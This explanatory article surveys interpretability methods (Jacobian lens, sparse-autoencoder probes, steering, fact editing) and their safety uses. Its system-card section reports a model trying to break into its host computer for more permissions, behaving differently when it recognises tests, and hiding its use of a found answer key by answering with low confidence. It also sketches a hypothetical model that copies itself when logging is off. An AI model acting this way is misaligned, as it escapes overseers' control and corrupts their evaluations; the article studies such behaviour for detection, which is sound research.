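J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives one direction per token. A small push along the "soccer" direction tends to make the model more likely to say "soccer", either now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because a concept's effect on one prompt might depend on that prompt's peculiarities.

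There are more of these directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any activation could be written as a combination of them. The researchers therefore counted only combinations of a few directions, typically no more than 25, which is about how many seem to be meaningfully active at once. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in every layer.

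In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was among the strongest tokens in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left everything else unchanged, it answered "Rugby".

This is less surprising than it sounds, because they had built the directions to influence what the model says. So they ran a stricter test. For each concept, they found a second direction from the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about that concept. They then split this second direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically made up only 6–7% of the direction's variance, and a remainder.

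| What the researchers swapped | New concept reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 88% |
| Part of the concept's direction inside the J-space | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The researchers scaled all three changes to the same size, so the small part's greater effect didn't come from a larger change. Even the remainder's 5% seems to have come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers prevented this.

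The J-space also contains intermediate steps of silent reasoning. In one experiment, a model had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The result complicates judging a description of a network by how much of the activations it reproduces. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation, but a description could reach that figure and still omit the 6–7% that determines what the model can report. Conversely, a description limited to the J-space would leave out nearly everything else. In one test, the model used a passage's tense without making it available as a word. It continued the passage correctly in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers had asked about the tense.

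According to Anthropic, most of what Claude does doesn't depend on its J-space. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model lost its more complex reasoning abilities but could still hold a normal conversation, recall simple facts and write fluently and grammatically. The communities described by Shilov and colleagues mostly handle these same simpler tasks, although in a different and much smaller model.

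The Jacobian lens is approximate. It has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. As with the dictionaries, the full list of directions is far longer than the 25 or so active at once.

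## What knowing the units would let us do

Companies and safety researchers want to make practical use of a network's units. Goodfire compares this goal to ordinary programming, where engineers can understand, debug and edit their software. The easiest use would be detecting a property, such as whether a user is planning to cause harm. Changing the model's behavior or editing its stored knowledge is harder, and showing that it contains nothing dangerous is hardest. In each case, reading the units is worthwhile only if it works better than methods that don't involve reading them.

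### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionary features on the task of recognising chatbot requests from users who want to do harm. Using a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, they compared an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream with a classifier that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

They deliberately made the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Both sets included harmful requests with a jailbreak (wording meant to stop a model from refusing), but the test used new jailbreaks. Both also included requests that only looked harmful. For example, some training prompts asked how many words a dangerous instruction contained, and some test prompts asked for synonyms of its key words. The team expected features to have an advantage because an ordinary probe can pick up any accidental difference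 between harmful and harmless examples, while a few features that match real concepts should be unaffected by most of them.

The linear probe generalized better instead. Its AUROC was 1.0, a perfect score, on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single feature could separate even the training examples. Groups of about twenty features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap.

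One reason is that the dictionary loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on prompts like those in training but by 0.048 on the new kinds. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

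The features were more useful for checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless examples contained questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

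### The same comparison on 113 tasks

Harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They concentrated on conditions that make it hard to train a good probe, where readable features seemed most likely to help:

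- very few training examples, sometimes only two
- many more examples of one answer than of the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language

To avoid rewarding lucky results, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task using separate validation data, then measured its performance on the test data. They did this once with feature probes among the options and once without them.

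With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but allowing feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because some methods score best in validation by luck. When examples were scarce or unbalanced, feature probes scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks, again without raising the average test score. Validation data aren't reliable for choosing a method when labels are wrong or the test examples differ, so for those conditions the researchers compared a feature probe directly with an ordinary one. The feature probe did worse on average.

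Readable labels sometimes helped. In one task, a probe had to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the English training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. On sentences in another language, a probe that used only the feature with the most relevant label scored 0.024 higher than one that used all eight.

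In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They also warn that a dictionary's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

These results count against current dictionaries more than against the idea that features are directions. A linear probe also reads a direction, and in Gemma 2 it found one that tracked harmful intent almost perfectly, though it needed thousands of labelled examples.

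### Steering compared with asking

Steering a model with a feature can look impressive in a demonstration, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared feature steering with other ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. The concepts came from the published labels of dictionary features, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, so every concept had a feature that supposedly stood for it.

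A language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the overall score 0. The same study measured how well each method detected the concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
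| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Poor labels caused much of the features' low detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did nearly as well, so many of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. The features chosen this way were no better for steering.

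The linear probe shows the difference between the tasks most clearly. It was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are

(c + n, n)

where c is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated. The best way to read the concept is to subtract the second number from the first, which leaves exactly c. A good probe will therefore use the direction (1, −1). But a stronger concept changes only the first number, so steering should push along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which makes the activation look as if the unrelated property had changed too. The difference between average activations avoids this problem when n is equally common in both groups.

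Stronger steering also had a cost. With every method, increasing the strength made the model follow the user's instruction less well.

### A partial reversal in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results were unfair to dictionaries, because language models had written the features' labels from examples. They used Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in a Gemma 2 dictionary, they looked for a tag whose posts often activated the feature while other posts rarely did. They also dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, but this made only a modest difference.

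With the new labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler, and it still worked better than the features. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a demanding standard because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested how well its feature steered, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched pairs of features and tags, up to 50 from each forum. The second result shows that some dictionary features steer well when they have accurate labels, but the dictionary may still have no good feature for the particular concept someone needs.

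Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage and don't recommend it for products. They think it is more useful for checking labels. If steering with a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label probably isn't just a coincidence in the texts that suggested it.

Other researchers are trying to make steering with features more reliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar directions works better than using one, as we might expect if a dictionary has split one concept into several features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether simple statistics about a feature, such as which other features are active with it, can predict the side effects of steering.

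### Editing a fact

Steering lasts only while someone keeps intervening, whereas editing the weights permanently changes the model's answer to a question such as where the Eiffel Tower is. It seems natural to find where the model stores the fact and edit the weights there.

To locate a fact in a model, researchers can add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations in one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared these results with how well edits worked in different layers. Knowing which layer seemed to store the fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked well in other layers.

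An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer that stores the fact, because the residual stream adds up the contributions of all the layers. Suppose layer 6 adds 4 to the score of "Paris" whenever the text is about the Eiffel Tower, and no other layer affects the scores of "Paris" or "Rome". An editor could change layer 6 so that it adds 4 to "Rome" instead, or leave layer 6 alone and make layer 12 add 8 to "Rome". The model answers "Rome" in both cases, but after the second edit it still stores the original fact, and layers 7 to 11 can still use it.

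So the location of a fact may matter more for removing it than for just changing the model's answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Phillip Guo and colleagues, supports this. They traced which parts of a model look up a fact and edited only those parts. These edits held up better when the question was rephrased, and retraining the model to give the old answer was harder. Hase and colleagues' finding is therefore strong evidence against one way of choosing where to edit, but it doesn't show that knowing the mechanism is useless.

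Dictionary features haven't yet proved good at removing knowledge from language models. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an attempt to remove knowledge about biological weapons by holding related features at fixed values, but it worked less well than simpler methods. Researchers had more success using features to remove gender bias from a classifier, though deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Smith and colleagues see some promise in using features to remove knowledge from image generators.

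### Internal features in a safety assessment

Developers have begun to use units when assessing their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains several examples.

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic trained a probe for this recognition and detected it between 8% and 17% of the time. When researchers suppressed the corresponding directions, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is useful evidence that a prompt couldn't have provided, but it is reassuring only to the extent that the suppression worked. If the model still recognised many of the tests by other means, it could still have behaved differently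 than it would in real use.

Another investigation looked at cases where the model tried to break into the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Dictionary features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active in these cases. Suppressing the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive. Those features had apparently helped to restrain it, because recognising an action as a security risk is a reason not to take it. The labels were probably accurate, but they didn't show which way the features pushed the model's behaviour.

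Directions for emotions were similarly surprising. Those for positive emotions tended to make harmful actions, such as deleting important data, more likely, although someone who had seen only the labels would probably have guessed the opposite.

Anthropic also trained a second model to describe Mythos's activations in words. In one test, Mythos came across the answer key. According to the description of its activations, a very confident answer would "look suspicious", and Mythos then gave the correct answer with low confidence. Such descriptions can be wrong, because the second model may guess, but this one fitted what Mythos did. The description covered the activations as a whole, and no single labelled unit revealed the behaviour. People still don't know in detail how the second model produces its descriptions.

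### Why absence is harder to show

One good example is enough to show that a model sometimes behaves deceptively, but proving that it never will requires ruling out every mechanism that could produce deception, on inputs nobody has tried.

A random sample of units can't show that a network has no dangerous ones. If researchers examine 500 neurons, as Cammarata did in GPT-2 XL, and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the neurons are dangerous. That would still allow up to about 1,800 dangerous neurons in GPT-2 XL and about 2,700 in Llama 3.1 8B.

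Researchers could examine every neuron instead. The table shows how much work this would be for two fairly small models, counting only MLP neurons and assuming one minute per neuron and 2,000 working hours a year.

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 307,200 | 458,752 |
| Working years to read them all | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Pairs of neurons | 47 billion | 105 billion |
| Groups of three | 4.8 quadrillion | 16 quadrillion |

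Reading the neurons is feasible, especially if AI agents do most of the reading. The number of possible interactions between neurons is the greater obstacle. Most pairs will never matter, and researchers can skip pairs that are never active together. But if each neuron in Llama were strongly active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, about 4,600 neurons would be strongly active on a typical token, forming about 10.5 million pairs.

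### Mapping everything or looking for deception

Cammarata thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one vague concept in it. A network may produce deceptive behaviour, for example, from many smaller parts that don't match any everyday idea. A researcher who looks only for deception will have trouble recognising those parts among unexplained neurons. With a complete map, the researcher could look up which parts contribute to deception instead of guessing in advance.

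The system card gives this argument some support. Anthropic's researchers had good labels for a few features but learned what those features did only by suppressing them. A map of the connections might have shown beforehand that the security-risk features restrained the model.

The detection experiments suggest otherwise. Harmful intent is also a vague concept, yet a simple probe detected it almost perfectly without anyone first identifying the model's units. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat dictionary features at detecting deceptive behaviour. But a probe has to be trained on correctly labelled examples, and people would have none for a kind of deception they had never noticed.

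Neel Nanda objects that even a complete set of accurate labels might not be enough, because neurons with harmless labels could be dangerous in combination, like the ones for pointed objects and socks that the Hindustan Times mentions.

Suppose a model copies itself to another computer when a score is above 1. One neuron responds when the user is away, another when logging is switched off, and a third when a task is running out of time. Each adds 0.4 to the score, so any two give 0.8, which is too low to trigger copying, but all three give 1.2. We could label each neuron accurately and still not learn from the labels that the three together make the model copy itself.

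Cammarata has a good reply to this example, because his map would include connections as well as labels. A researcher could work backwards from the dangerous action to everything that raises its score. This would find the three neurons without testing quadrillions of groups.

Checking becomes harder when many neurons contribute. If 20 neurons each add at most 0.4, their combined effect could reach 8, far above the threshold. But perhaps no real text activates more than two of them at once. A check based on the largest possible total would then wrongly flag a harmless model, while a check based on ordinary text could miss a rare, dangerous combination. The 20 neurons have about a million possible combinations of active and inactive. In a real network, earlier layers also determine which combinations can occur, and attention can bring in information from anywhere in the text.

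The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether networks usually have a later neuron that detects an important combination. If they do, that neuron's label should reveal the combination, and a complete map would be close to what Cammarata hopes for. If the contributions only add up in the residual stream, no neuron has to stand for the plan. Shilov and colleagues found groups showing that some behaviours depend on few neurons, but these groups covered only about a tenth of prompts, mostly with simple behaviours such as completing phrases.

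Most other uses of interpretability don't need this kind of completeness. Smith and colleagues think that an approximate understanding could be enough to debug a strange failure, or even to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. An explanation that misses half the causes of a failure may still lead to a fix, but an assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is much weaker if it leaves out even a few of the model's mechanisms.

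Researchers can measure how often they miss hidden behaviour by deliberately training models to deceive and giving them to a team that doesn't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues planned to work on models of this kind after putting less effort into dictionaries. Even a team that found the hidden behaviour in 20 out of 20 models could have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Deliberately trained behaviour may also be easier to find than behaviour that arose unintentionally.
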